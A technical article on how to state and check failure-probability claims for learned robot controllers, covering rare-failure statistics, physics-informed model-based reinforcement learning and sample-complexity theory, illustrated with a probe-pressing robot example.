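# Statistical assurance of learned robot controllers whose failures are too rare to test

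## What a safety claim about a learned robot controller says

A robot controller is the rule that turns what a robot senses into its next action. Engineers can write that rule by hand, or a training procedure can fit it to data, usually by adjusting a neural network until the robot does its task well. A controller trained this way is called a learned controller, or policy. Learning is attractive where hand-written rules do poorly, such as when a robot must press an instrument against soft tissue that differs from patient to patient. But before a hospital or the operator of a nuclear plant can use such a robot, somebody has to state how often it will do harm, and that rate may be so low that no affordable series of trials would show a single failure.

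### A controller in a loop

A robot that plays back a fixed list of actions, whatever happens around it, runs in open loop. The learned controllers discussed here run in closed loop, which means they take in the robot's state before each action. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop with a set of states, a set of actions and a dynamics function, which gives the next state from the present state and action. The controller's actions therefore affect which states it meets next. A small early error can tilt the probe to an angle that never came up in training, and the next action starts from there. So the failure rate depends on both the controller and its surroundings.

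Their tutorial demonstrates this in simulation. They trained a controller for a running robot, let it run for 200,000 steps, and then halved the damping in the joints, as lubrication might. The controller's performance dropped sharply, although the controller itself had not changed.

They had trained it by reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method in which the controller acts, receives a numerical reward, and the training procedure adjusts it to raise its expected total reward. Model-free methods make this adjustment directly from experience. Model-based methods use a dynamics model, a function that predicts the robot's next state, to try out actions before the robot performs them. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) divides model-based methods into those that learn the model from data and those that start from a known one. Control engineers also commonly use a model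 between these two, which Vernade and colleagues call a gray-box model, where the engineer knows the form of the equations but not all the numbers in them.

The attraction of a model is that it saves trials. *Towards Autonomous Navigation in Endovascular Interventions* (2025), which deals with steering instruments through blood vessels, gives the usual trade: model-free methods typically need large amounts of data, model-based methods need less, and errors in a learned model can produce a worse controller. (Training in a simulator does not by itself make a method model-based. Many algorithms treat the simulator as if it were the world and never plan with it.)

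### The parts of a claim

A safety claim needs a failure event, an operating distribution, a failure probability and a confidence level before anyone can try to check it. An example is the claim, made at 95% confidence, that the contact force will exceed a given limit in fewer than one in a million presses on the adult patients of a given clinic. The statement "this robot is safe" has none of these four parts, so nobody can check it.

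The failure event is the outcome that must not happen, defined precisely enough that two people watching the same trial would agree on whether it happened. *ROBOGATE* (2026), a method for testing robots that pick up and place objects, sorts failures into missed grasps, lost grips, collisions and timeouts. It tolerates no collisions and treats timeouts as poor performance. A team that counted timeouts as safety failures would report a higher failure rate for the same robot. The team also has to settle the definition before the trials. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey, describes a protocol in which experimenters write the success criteria before the run and someone who didn't write them scores it. This matters more when the event is very rare, because the only evidence may be a single press that someone later reclassifies as a sensor glitch.

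The operating distribution describes how often each condition occurs in real use, including the types of patients or surfaces, the disturbances and the sensor errors. A list of permitted conditions is not enough, because it leaves out these frequencies. *ROBOGATE* lets friction vary from 0.05 to 1.2 and the mass of the object from 50 grams to 2 kilograms, but these ranges don't show whether slippery objects turn up daily or once a year. *Physical AI* (2026), another survey, therefore requires a defined distribution of disturbances for any probability estimate. The distribution typically comes from real-world data or expert knowledge, according to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024), so some judgement usually goes into it. Reliability engineers call it an "operational profile", and according to *Assurance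 2.0* (2020), random tests can justify a claim about failure probability if they follow that profile.

*Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) defines the failure probability as the expected value of f(x) over the distribution of scenarios, where f(x) is 1 if scenario x ends in a failure and 0 if it does not. Each scenario that ends in failure therefore adds to the total in proportion to how often it occurs.

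The figure needs a unit as well. He and colleagues cite failure thresholds of one in a billion per flight hour for aircraft and one in ten thousand per item for robots that handle objects. Comparing the two requires knowing how many items the robot handles per hour. At 600 an hour, the second threshold would allow a failure about every 17 hours.

### The probe example

Suppose a robot arm presses a probe against a surface once per task. The probe could be an ultrasound head on a patient's abdomen or a thickness gauge on a pipe wall. The peak force during the press is what matters, and we measure it in standard units, the number of standard deviations above the average peak force. If the average were 5 newtons and the standard deviation 0.8 newtons, a value of 4.75 would mean 8.8 newtons.

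In the model, the peak force follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a task fails if the force exceeds 4.75. The failure probability is the area under the bell curve beyond 4.75, about 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ per task. A robot that makes 50,000 presses a year would fail about once in twenty years, and a hundred such robots would fail about five times a year in total.

Small changes to the claim move this figure a good deal:

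| Change | Failure probability |
|---|---|
| None | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ per task |
| Failure event: limit at 4.5 instead of 4.75 | 3.4 × 10⁻⁶ per task |
| Operating distribution: standard deviation 10% larger | 7.9 × 10⁻⁶ per task |
| Operating distribution: for one patient in 100, average force higher by 1 unit | 1.9 × 10⁻⁶ per task |
| Unit: per hour, at 30 tasks an hour | 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ per hour |

A 10% increase in the spread of forces makes failure nearly eight times as likely, but it takes a few hundred presses to detect. In the fourth row, the overall risk less than doubles, but a patient in the affected minority runs about 87 times the risk of the others, and nobody could tell that from the clinic's average.

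Assuming that the forces are normally distributed simplifies the calculation, but nothing in the physics of contact requires them to be. A probe that slips or catches on a rib may produce large forces far more often than a normal distribution predicts. Measurements near the average give very little evidence about the distribution 4.75 standard deviations above it, so the assumption will need a separate test later.

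### How likely and how sure

To support a safety claim, an engineer collects data and computes an upper bound on the failure probability. The confidence level is how often the true failure probability would fall at or below the computed bound if many engineers repeated this procedure with fresh data. People misread this part of the claim most often. A claim at 95% confidence does not mean that the robot works 95% of the time. Asking for more confidence makes the bound looser without changing the robot. A record without failures that supports "at most one in a million" at 95% confidence supports only about 2.3 in a million at 99.9%.

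Many safety engineers instead use "confidence" to mean how strongly an assessor believes the claim. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, separate uncertainty in the world (how many sensors will fail during a mission) from uncertainty about the world (whether the evidence is conclusive). A failure probability expresses the first kind, and belief in the claim concerns the second. Bloomfield and Rushby state that this belief is a subjective judgement, although test results can inform it.

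The two kinds of uncertainty do combine, and the result is rather discouraging. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, consider an expert who believes that a system's failure probability is below y, with a doubt of x that it might be higher. What is the worst that this belief allows? If the expert is right, the failure probability could still be as high as y. If the expert is wrong, the system could fail every time. The chance that the next task fails is therefore at most

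(1 − x)y + x = x + y − xy.

Doubt counts as much in the sum as the failure probability. To guarantee a failure probability of at most one in a thousand by arguing for one in ten thousand, the expert needs 99.91% belief in the argument. In the probe example, 95% belief in "one in a million" guarantees only that the next press has at most about a 5% chance of failing.

Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that this is a worst case. They mention that an expert might instead argue that the claim is wrong by a factor of 100 at most, but they think such models are harder to defend. For the probe, the bound would then be about six in a million, and five of those six would still come from the doubt. So past a certain point, claiming an even smaller failure probability is worth little unless the doubt shrinks too.

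A statistical confidence level does not cover doubt about the assumptions behind it. *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, published by DNV, a company that provides assurance to industry, lists these assumptions: that the simulator or test rig resembles the real system well enough, that the operating distribution is appropriate, and that the conditions behind the statistics hold. If the forces on real patients vary more than the assumed distribution allows, a 99.9% bound can be wrong even if the engineer computed it carefully.

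### Why a good average is not enough

A controller that earns a high reward in training may still injure people. Reinforcement learning trains a controller to maximize expected total reward, and as Vernade and colleagues point out, that objective includes safety only if the designer writes it into the costs. Even then, the controller may break the safety limits while it learns.

Suppose the designer does include overloads in the reward, so that each good press earns 1 point and each overload loses a million. If each press has a one-in-a-million chance of causing an overload, the expected reward per press is about zero, and the robot does as much harm as good. But a test of 1,000 presses has a 99.9% chance of recording no overload and giving a perfect average of 1. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, make the same argument about a car whose maker holds that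 one accident outweighs 100 million miles of faultless driving. When they tested 50 versions of a controller for a simulated humanoid, saved at different stages of training, 36 finished ordinary random testing without a fall, which left no way to rank those 36.

Success rates have the same weakness, and on real hardware the samples are far smaller. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) puts the usual number of trials in robot manipulation at 10 to 60. A controller that fails once in 10,000 presses has a 99.4% chance of completing 60 without a failure, and one that fails once in a million has a 99.99% chance. Both will almost always get a perfect score, even though the first fails 100 times as often.

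### Failures that nobody can provoke

Measuring the failure rate by making the robot fail and counting the failures can cause serious harm. In a hospital, a rough estimate of a one-in-a-million overload rate would need ten overloads, which would take about ten million presses and injure ten patients. In a plant, a failure might damage a pipe that is hard to reach for repair. He and colleagues say that real-world testing does not scale because of the cost, the time and the risk to life and property. Corso, Moss and colleagues, in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, note that such testing can be too dangerous while a system is still in development.

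An engineer can overload a rubber phantom or a spare length of pipe without hurting anyone, and such tests are worth doing. Ten overloads in ten presses on the hardest phantom in the laboratory show that the controller can fail. But the safety claim is about how often it will fail in use, and the tests don't measure how often it will meet a surface like that.

Two questions remain. The first is how much less data learning needs when it uses structure, meaning knowledge that the engineer fixes before learning starts, such as equations of motion, conservation laws, symmetries or physical limits. The second is what can substitute for failures that are never observed. Candidates include long records without a failure, simulations that concentrate on dangerous conditions, and force limits that the robot enforces as it runs. A safety case, the structured argument that a system is acceptably safe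 for a stated use, has to make the assumptions behind each of these explicit.

Reducing the number of trials a robot needs to learn a task does not establish how often its controller will fail, and may make that harder to determine. Physics built into the model might let a robot learn to press a probe in fifty trials instead of fifty thousand. The controller could still fail once in ten thousand presses, and there would be 49,950 fewer trials in which to notice a failure.

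## Building known physics into a learned model

An ordinary neural network that predicts a robot's next state does not include the equations of motion for rigid bodies, so it has to learn from recorded motion that a heavy link needs more torque than a light one. If an engineer builds the equations into the model, the model needs data only for what the equations do not specify, such as the exact mass of each link or the friction in a joint.

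### The learning loop

Model-based reinforcement learning repeats a short cycle. The robot runs its current controller and records each state, action and next state. A training procedure fits the dynamics model to all the records so far. A second procedure then improves the controller inside the model, where a mistake can't injure anyone, and the robot runs the new controller to collect more data. Richard Sutton published this cycle in 1991 as the Dyna algorithm, and *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning of Koopman eNMPC* (Mayfrank, Velioglu and colleagues, 2025) describes many later methods as "Dyna-style".

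The controller gets most of its practice in the learned model. In *Physics-Informed Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Ramesh and Ravindran (2022) train the controller on about a million steps in the model (1,000 batches of 64 paths, each 16 steps long) for every 1,000-step episode on the robot.

Three older methods show what a model can do without any physics in it. PILCO, which Deisenroth and Rasmussen published in 2011, fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that attaches an uncertainty to each prediction. It then calculates how a small change in the controller would alter the predicted outcome. PETS (2018) uses an ensemble of neural networks, trained separately to predict the same thing, and picks each action by predicting the results of many action sequences. MBPO, by Janner and colleagues (2019), also uses an ensemble but trains a controller on short predicted paths. According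 to Mayfrank and colleagues, MBPO produced controllers about as good as those of the best model-free methods on several benchmarks, with far fewer real steps. None of the three methods contains equations of motion, so any real steps they save come from having a model at all.

### How errors grow along an imagined path

Each imagined step starts from the state that the model predicted one step earlier, so errors carry over. Suppose the model makes a fresh error of at most ε at every step, and the dynamics multiply any existing error by a factor a. After n steps the error can reach

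ε(1 + a + a² + … + aⁿ⁻¹).

If a is below 1, the motion damps old errors and the sum levels off. If a is above 1, the sum grows exponentially. For a model that predicts the force on the probe with a fresh error of 0.01 newtons per step, the worst case looks like this:

| Factor a | After 16 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.08 N | 0.10 N |
| 1.0 | 0.16 N | 1.0 N |
| 1.1 | 0.36 N | about 1,400 N |

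No probe presses with 1,400 newtons, and the prediction became worthless long before that step. But even an error of 0.36 newtons matters when failures are rare. It equals 0.45 standard deviations, using the standard deviation of 0.8 newtons from the probe example. If the model underestimates every peak by that much and puts the overload probability at one in a million, the true probability is about 8.5 in a million.

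Ramesh and Ravindran measured this growth in seven simulated tasks. They used the Lyapunov exponent, the average rate at which two paths that start close together move apart:

λ = (1/t) ln(distance at time t ÷ distance at the start).

The exponent was slightly negative in three tasks (reaching with a two-link arm, swinging up a pendulum, and swinging up a pole on a cart). It was between 0.32 and 0.81 in four harder tasks, which had more poles or unpowered joints. On a cart with three poles, a plain neural network accumulated an error of 18.3 over 16 steps, compared with 1.4 for a network with physics built in. The controller trained using the plain network never solved that task.

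MBPO limits the effect of model errors by keeping the imagined paths short and starting them from states the robot has visited. Mayfrank and colleagues stop after eight steps. Rewards beyond the end of the path then have to come from a separate learned estimate, which has its own errors.

Training also tends to favour controllers that the model gets wrong. Suppose a hundred candidate controllers all press with a true average force of 5 newtons, and the model's prediction for each is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.3 newtons. The gentlest-looking controller will then have a predicted force of about 4.25 newtons. Mayfrank and colleagues describe the outcome as over-optimistic simulated results followed by failures in the real world. Their remedy, taken from MBPO, is to draw one network from the ensemble at random for each imagined step, so that no controller benefits for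 long from the errors of a single network.

### Known equations with a learned correction

The most direct way to use physics is to keep the engineer's equations and learn only what they get wrong:

next state = known equations(state, action) + learned correction(state, action).

The engineer must know the full equations here, including rough values for masses, lengths and friction. The survey *Embedding Physics Priors in Robot Learning* (Piccinini, Schulze and colleagues, 2026) gives an early example from 2010, in which Nguyen-Tuong and Peters used the rigid-body equations as the mean of a Gaussian process. A Gaussian process typically returns to its mean where it has no data, so for an arm in an unfamiliar posture it predicts roughly what the equations predict. A neural network has no such default, so its correction could be almost anything in a posture missing from the training data. *A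 Survey on Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) mentions a neural-network version, in which researchers trained a recurrent network (one with a memory of earlier steps) on the differences between simulated and real robot trajectories.

*Reinforcement Twinning via Twin-Calibrated Bayesian Policy Search and Replay-Driven Identification* (Mendez, Schena and colleagues, 2026) deliberately used a physics model whose equations had the wrong form, so that no choice of parameter values could fix them. The test was on a simulated fluid-flow problem, not a robot. The method rescaled the flawed model's prediction of the total reward and added a correction learned from measured rewards. Although the model's own predictions were badly biased, they gave the search a better starting point than an unguided search had. The guided search kept this lead as long as it could move away from the region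 the model favoured, but when it was held too tightly to that region, the unguided search eventually overtook it.

### Networks that learn energies

Lagrangian networks ask less of the engineer, who supplies the form of the equations and lets the network find the quantities in them. Take a single joint with angle q, velocity q′ and acceleration q″. Its kinetic energy is ½M(q)q′², where M(q) is the inertia at that angle, and its potential energy is V(q). The Lagrangian is the difference,

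L = ½M(q)q′² − V(q),

and the motion follows from the Euler–Lagrange equation, where τ is the motor torque:

d/dt(∂L/∂q′) − ∂L/∂q = τ.

Working out the derivatives gives

M(q)q″ + ½(dM/dq)q′² + dV/dq = τ.

So anyone who knows M and V at every angle knows the whole equation. For an arm with several joints, the same steps lead to

M(q)q″ + C(q, q′)q′ + g(q) = τ.

Here M(q) is the inertia matrix, C(q, q′)q′ collects the Coriolis and centripetal forces that arise when several joints move at once, and g(q) is gravity. In a Deep Lagrangian Network, which Lutter and colleagues introduced in 2019, one network learns V(q) and another learns a triangular matrix L(q) (a different L from the Lagrangian). The program keeps the diagonal entries of L(q) positive and computes M as L(q) times its transpose, so that every motion has positive kinetic energy. It then differentiates M to get C and V to get g.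 To predict the next state, the program solves the equation for q″ and advances the arm's state by one small time step.

A Lagrangian network needs less data partly because it can extrapolate to faster motions. The networks for M and V take only positions as input, and the equation fixes how the forces depend on velocity. A Lagrangian network fitted to slow motion therefore predicts that the Coriolis and centripetal forces quadruple when every joint moves twice as fast. An ordinary network would need fast motions in its data to learn this, and a clinic would like to avoid fast motions near a patient.

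Cranmer and colleagues (2020) let a network learn the Lagrangian from position and velocity without splitting it into kinetic and potential energy. Piccinini and colleagues note that this covers more kinds of system, such as charged particles, but gives up some of the structure. Hamiltonian networks learn the total energy H as a function of position q and momentum p, and derive the motion from q′ = ∂H/∂p and p′ = −∂H/∂q + τ. However, robot sensors measure velocity, and converting it to momentum requires the mass matrix M, which the network was supposed to find. Das, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Lagrangian Neural Networks into the Dyna Framework for Reinforcement Learning*, chose the Lagrangian form because the Hamiltonian one would have required a change of coordinates.

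Both kinds assume that energy enters only through the motors and is never lost, but real joints lose energy to friction. A network that conserves energy exactly would predict that a pendulum swings forever, no matter how much data it is trained on.

### Symmetry and the shape of the body

If a walking robot's left and right halves match, the right action in a mirrored situation is the mirror image of the original action. Engineers can build this rule into the network, so that every recorded stumble to the left also counts as a stumble to the right. They only need to know the symmetry, and the network learns everything else. The rule fails when the halves differ, for instance because one knee has worn or a cable runs down one side. Building in a mirror rule would be risky for the probe, because a human abdomen looks symmetrical from outside but the liver lies mostly on the right.

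*Articulated-Body Dynamics Network* (Shin, Ren and colleagues, 2026) builds the robot's skeleton into the controller. A shoulder motor has to move the upper arm and everything attached to it. A standard algorithm adds up the inertias of the arm's links from the hand inwards. Each link passes its inertia to the link it hangs from, minus the part that the joint between them lets move freely. The controller follows the same order of calculation, with learned numbers in place of the masses. The engineer only has to know which link attaches to which, and the robot's design file lists that.

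This design builds the physics into the controller itself, which learns by a model-free method, without a dynamics model for the robot to practise in. Shin and colleagues made the trunk of a simulated humanoid 1.5 to 2 times heavier after training to test how the controller copes with a changed body. Their controller kept 91% of its score, while a plain network kept 78%. For a one-legged hopping robot, the figures were 62% and 55%. The skeleton is a tree, with no closed loops, which is a weakness for the probe example. An arm pressing on a patient lying on a table forms a loop with the table and the floor, and the network would have to learn the effects of that loop from data.

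### Penalties for breaking the equations

Engineers can also leave the network's structure unchanged and penalize it during training whenever its output breaks a known equation, a method that works with almost any network. Piccinini and colleagues point out that physics built into the network's structure still constrains it when the robot runs, while a penalty acts only during training and has a lasting effect only through the fitted parameters. A network trained with a penalty can therefore still break the equation later, in a state unlike those it trained on.

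PIPER, a method by Chandra, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Informed Policy Optimization via Analytic Dynamics Regularization*, applies the penalty to the controller. At each step it takes the exact inertia, Coriolis, gravity and contact terms from the simulator. A separate network predicts the acceleration that a torque would cause. PIPER then computes

r = M(q) × (predicted acceleration) + (all other forces) − (chosen torque)

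and penalizes the controller by the square of r.

It's not obvious why this should help. If the network predicted accelerations perfectly, r would be zero for every torque, because a simulated arm obeys its equations of motion whatever the motors do. So r seems to measure the network's prediction error, multiplied by the inertia. The penalty may steer the controller away from torques whose effects the network predicts badly. That could well make learning smoother, but it is different from teaching the controller mechanics. Chandra and colleagues instead say that the penalty prunes physically impossible actions from the search. They acknowledge that PIPER relies on an accurate simulator, and that very soft objects and differences between the simulator and the real world remain open problems.

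### Ensembles with partial physics

Mayfrank and colleagues combined a penalty with an ensemble, in a setting where they pretended to know only part of the physics. Their plant was a simulated chemical reactor with two states, concentration and temperature. They assumed that they knew how inflow, outflow and cooling affect both, but not the reaction rate R. For the concentration c, with production rate ρ and volume V, that gives

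dc/dt = (1 − c)ρ/V − R.

Each of ten networks predicts the concentration, the temperature and R. The penalty rises when these predictions are inconsistent with each other. The program can check this at 2,000 invented operating points without running the plant, which is why the method needs less data.

An ensemble normally also shows where the data is probably too thin, because the ten networks' predictions differ there. Building the same physics into every network could weaken this warning. If the inflow term is wrong, it biases all ten predictions in the same direction, so they stay close together, and someone who looks only at the spread would wrongly conclude that they are accurate.

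### How much data physics saves

Separating the benefit of physics from the benefit of having a model requires testing three learners: one without a model, one with a plain model and one with a physics-based model. Of the five studies in the table below, only Ramesh and Ravindran's tested all three. Every comparison was in simulation.

| Study and task | With physics | Without physics | Runs per method |
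|---|---|---|---|
| Ramesh and Ravindran, three easier tasks | 125,000 steps | plain model 250,000; model-free 1.25 million | 5 |
| Ramesh and Ravindran, four harder tasks | 500,000 steps | plain model 2 million, and it failed on three; model-free 10 million | 5 |
| Das and colleagues, balancing a pendulum | 30,000 steps | model-free 90,000 | not given |
| Chandra and colleagues, reaching | 13,250 steps | same method without penalty 24,250 | 5 |
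| Chandra and colleagues, pushing a block | 310,000 steps | same method without penalty 420,000 | 5 |
| Chandra and colleagues, picking and placing | 362,000 steps | same method without penalty 470,000 | 5 |
| Mayfrank and colleagues, reactor | better between 200 and 500 steps | plain ensemble, equal after 500 | 10 |
| Shin and colleagues, walking, running and hopping | faster on most tasks, no step count | other network designs | 5 |

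In the first two rows, having any model cut the number of steps by a factor of five, and physics cut it again by a factor of two on the easier tasks and four on the harder ones. These factors are rough. The step counts are identical for every task within a group, so they look like training budgets that the experimenters set, and not like the moment at which each method reached a given score. The factor of four also undersells the physics somewhat, because the plain model didn't solve three of the four harder tasks even with the larger budget. (The model-free method solved all seven.)

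On the easier tasks, adding physics improved the model far more than the controller. For the pole on a cart, the physics-based model was about 25 times as accurate over one step, but the two controllers scored almost the same, 900.0 and 899.4 out of 1,000. Ramesh and Ravindran conclude that accuracy matters mainly where small errors grow quickly.

Das and colleagues set a clear target, an average return of −200, but their experiment can't isolate the effect of physics because their other model-based learner, which needed about 36,500 steps, also had physical constraints in its training. The comparison shows only that one way of including physics beat another by about 18% on a single pendulum. Replacing the usual training procedure with a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating hidden quantities from noisy measurements, reduced the number of steps slightly further, to 28,500.

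The PIPER comparison is cleaner in this respect, since both controllers learn by the same method and only one has the penalty. On the reaching task, where the target was a 95% success rate, the saving was 45% with the learning algorithm in the table and 26% and 30% with two others. On the tasks with contact, it was between 20% and 26%. The 20% is for sliding a block to a distant target, where Chandra and colleagues say PIPER reached 95% success after 680,000 steps. But they also report success rates on that task of 92% for PIPER and 85% for the ordinary method. The two figures for PIPER conflict unless its success rate later fell, so the table omits this result. The penalty also made training 15 to 20% slower in computing time, which is a small drawback if robot time is the scarce resource.

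For the reactor, Mayfrank and colleagues found that after 500 steps, nine of the ten physics-based networks predicted a whole week of operation very accurately, while the plain networks were about as good as the physics-based ones had been after 20 steps. The controllers differed much less, perhaps because they were trained on paths of only eight steps and didn't need accurate predictions for a week. Each step represents an hour of plant time, so physics helped for about twelve days.

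The form of the controller mattered more than the physics in that experiment. The best controllers planned ahead with a Koopman model, which represents the two states as eight coordinates that change approximately linearly. These controllers learned only how much safety margin to keep from each limit. With or without physics in the ensemble, they learned faster and collected more reward than the neural-network controllers. The neural-network controllers learned at similar speeds with and without physics, but late in training, some of those without physics partly lost the ability to keep the reactor within its limits.

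Shin and colleagues saw the largest gains on humanoids and on tasks that involve fast movement. Their design did about as well as others on four-legged robots that followed a commanded speed and on a hopper that only had to stand. The final scores across four walking robots are less decisive than the learning curves suggest. On a normalized scale, their design scored 0.85 (interval 0.73 to 0.95) and the best alternative scored 0.79 (0.50 to 0.94). In a second simulator their design led clearly, with 0.97 against 0.73. They later ran controllers trained entirely in simulation on two real robots, a humanoid and a quadruped, which walked well on several surfaces.

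These experiments support at most about a two- to fourfold saving in data over a plain model, and only for simulated machines without friction or contact. The penalty experiments, which did include contact, suggest a saving of about a quarter. None of the experiments supports planning trials on the assumption that physics will cut the data needed by a factor of a thousand. Theorems about sample complexity give another way to estimate the saving.

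### Contact, friction and soft tissue

When the arm touches something, the equation of motion gains two terms:

M(q)q″ + C(q, q′)q′ + g(q) = τ − friction + J(q)ᵀF.

F is the contact force at the tip, and the matrix J(q)ᵀ converts it into torques at the joints. Ramesh and Ravindran left both terms out. For the probe, F determines whether the press counts as a failure, so a Lagrangian network could get all three terms on the left exactly right and still give no useful figure for overloads.

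Friction is hard to model because it has several forms. Coulomb friction keeps roughly the same strength at any speed and changes direction when the joint reverses. Viscous friction grows with speed. The Stribeck effect makes friction drop just after a joint starts to slide, which can make the joint jerk forward. *Physics-informed Neural Networks to Model and Control Robots* (2023) reports that Lagrangian and Hamiltonian networks had to be extended to include such energy losses before they could handle complex robots.

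Piccinini and colleagues list many of these extensions. Some researchers add a friction formula with a few unknown numbers, and others add an ordinary network for whatever torque remains unexplained. A formula needs less data but covers only the effect it describes. A network can represent more effects, but it needs enough recorded motion to separate friction from inertia, and it brings back much of the uncertainty that the physics removed. In the work closest to the probe example, Hu and colleagues (2026) combined a Lagrangian network with a friction formula and a learned correction for play in the gears. They used it to estimate contact forces on a real arm, along with the uncertainty of each estimate. However, Piccinini and colleagues report that Lagrangian methods have been tested mostly on simple machines with few joints.

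PIPER's results with contact don't easily carry over to a patient. The simulator supplied the contact forces, and the block's friction coefficient was fixed at 0.5. In a clinic, the robot has to find out the stiffness and friction of the tissue. None of the experiments in the table included a soft surface.

Soft tissue also stiffens as it compresses, so a simple spring law can fit the data and still fail near the limit. Suppose a team records presses up to 5 millimetres deep and fits a spring of 1 newton per millimetre, while the true force at a depth of x millimetres is 0.7x + 0.06x² newtons. The two differ by at most 0.4 newtons over the recorded range and agree exactly at 5 millimetres. The spring law predicts that the force will reach the overload limit of 8.8 newtons at a depth of 8.8 millimetres, but it actually does so at 7.6. The team could collect thousands more presses at ordinary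 depths and estimate the stiffness very precisely without discovering this error, because the law has the wrong shape and the difference is clear only at depths the robot is supposed to avoid.

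## What theory says about the data that structure saves

The sample complexity of a learning method is the number of samples it needs to reach a given accuracy. Theorems about it usually give the rate at which the error shrinks as the number of samples N grows, and leave out constant factors. A clinic therefore can't use them to calculate how many presses it will need, but they do show which kinds of prior knowledge change the rate.

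### Smooth functions and physical parameters

A dynamics model of a seven-joint arm has 21 inputs, namely the position, velocity and torque of each joint. Suppose the engineer assumes only that the arm's acceleration varies smoothly with these inputs. According to *Physics-informed machine learning* (2025), no algorithm can learn every function of d inputs with s derivatives of limited size at a faster rate than N^(−2s/(2s+d)) in squared error. With s = 1, the typical (root-mean-square) error falls as

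N^(−1/(2+d)).

With 21 inputs, the error falls as N^(−1/23), where N is the amount of data, so halving it takes 2²³, or about 8.4 million, times the data. An engineer who knows the equations has to estimate only a fixed number of physical parameters. Seven rigid links have 70, because each link has a mass, three numbers for its centre of mass and six for how the mass is spread. The error then falls as N^(−1/2), so halving it takes four times the data.

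The 8.4 million depends heavily on how much smoothness the engineer assumes:

| Assumption about the arm | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|
| One derivative | 8.4 million times as much |
| Two derivatives | about 5,800 times |
| Three derivatives | 512 times |
| Eleven derivatives | 15 times |
| Correct equations, unknown parameters | 4 times |

The first row probably overstates how much data physics saves for an arm that swings freely, because such an arm moves very smoothly. The row is more realistic when the probe touches a surface, because the force then changes slope abruptly.

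Both rates assume independent measurements with noise of bounded variance, and both average the error over the conditions that produced the data. The rate for smooth functions is a worst case over all such functions and assumes data spread over the whole region. The faster rate needs equations of the right form and motions that reveal every parameter. If the wrist never moves, the data contain no information about its inertia. Successive states in one press are strongly correlated, so a thousand of them carry less information than a thousand independent measurements.

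### Equations that leave something open

Many physical laws fall between these two cases. A partial differential equation for soft tissue, for instance, relates the deformation at each point to the deformation nearby but does not fix the values at the boundary. *Minimax Rates for imperfect Physics-Informed Regression* (Doumèche, 2026) proves that, for several common classes of linear equation, learning the solution when the equation is exact is about as hard as learning a smooth function with one fewer input. In a three-dimensional region, for example, the boundary values are still an unknown function of two variables.

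Knowing an equation that a function obeys may save only a little data. For a function with three inputs and three derivatives that obeys an equation such as Laplace's, halving the error takes 8 times the data without the equation and about 6.3 times with it.

Brogat-Motte, Bona-Pellissier and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Learning Rates for Physics-Informed Kernel Methods*, find larger savings in other cases. Their method fits n measurements and also checks a linear equation at m further points. Depending on the equation, the typical error can shrink as n^(−1/2) instead of n^(−1/4), so halving it takes 4 times as many measurements instead of 16 times as many. But to reach the best rate, m must grow at least as fast as n², which suggests about a million checks for 1,000 measurements, ignoring constants. A computer can do these checks easily if the engineer already knows the equation, but the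 saving may disappear if each check needs its own sensor reading.

Brogat-Motte and colleagues assume that the equation is correct. Doumèche allows it to be wrong and asks how large the mismatch can be before the equation stops helping. For a linear equation of order r, meaning that its highest derivative is the r-th, the threshold is proportional to

n^(−(s−r)/(2s+d)).

When the mismatch is above this threshold, the equation can lower the error by at most a constant factor. If s is greater than r, the threshold falls as data accumulate, so any fixed mismatch eventually exceeds it. An imperfect equation is therefore most useful when data are scarce. The threshold falls slowly, though. In the example with three inputs, a thousand times as much data lowers it by a factor of only 2.2.

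Past the threshold, the best choice is to give the equation no weight. Doumèche shows that a test on held-out data can set the weight almost as well as knowing the size of the mismatch would. Earlier, *Physics-informed machine learning as a kernel method* (Doumèche, Bach and colleagues, 2024) showed that such a method learns at a rate at least as fast as that of one relying on smoothness alone. This protection depends on the equation entering as a penalty, because a model with the equation built into its form can't drop it.

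### The linear quadratic regulator

Much of the theory of learned control concerns one simple problem, the linear quadratic regulator. The state x and the action u follow

xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + Buₜ + noise,

and each step costs xᵀQx + uᵀRu, which penalizes large deviations and large actions. If the engineer knows the matrices A and B, a standard equation (the Riccati equation) gives the best controller, which has the form u = Kx for a fixed matrix K. Real arms aren't linear, but near a fixed posture the approximation can be good.

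Dean, Mania and colleagues (2017), in *On the Sample Complexity of the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, estimate the unknown matrices A and B from N separate experiments with random actions. With n state variables and p actions, the error in each matrix shrinks in proportion to √((n + 2p)/N). An arm with 14 state variables and 7 torques has 294 numbers in A and B, and the guarantee at 95% confidence requires at least 239 experiments. Movements that the motors can barely excite take more experiments to learn.

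Dean and colleagues then design a controller that remains stable for every A and B within the estimated error. Its extra cost, relative to the best controller, shrinks as

√((n + p) log(1/δ)/N).

Here δ is the chance that the engineer draws a wrong conclusion from the experiments. Reducing δ from 5% to one in a million takes only about 4.6 times as much data, but this raises the confidence level without limiting the controller's failure probability. A controller that meets the cost bound could still overload a patient once in a thousand presses.

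Plug-in control, also called certainty equivalence, is simpler because it treats the estimated A and B as exact. Mania, Tu and Recht prove in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2019) that the extra cost of plug-in control shrinks as the square of the estimation error, and so as 1/N instead of 1/√N.

A version of the probe example with a single state variable shows why. Let xₜ be the peak force on press t, in standard units above the target, and suppose that part of each deviation carries over to the next press:

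xₜ₊₁ = axₜ + uₜ + noise.

The best correction is u = −ax, which leaves only the noise, with variance 1. If the engineer's estimate of a is off by e, a fraction e of each deviation remains, and the average of x² becomes 1/(1 − e²), or roughly 1 + e². This average is nearly flat around the best controller, so an error of 0.1 raises it by only about 1%.

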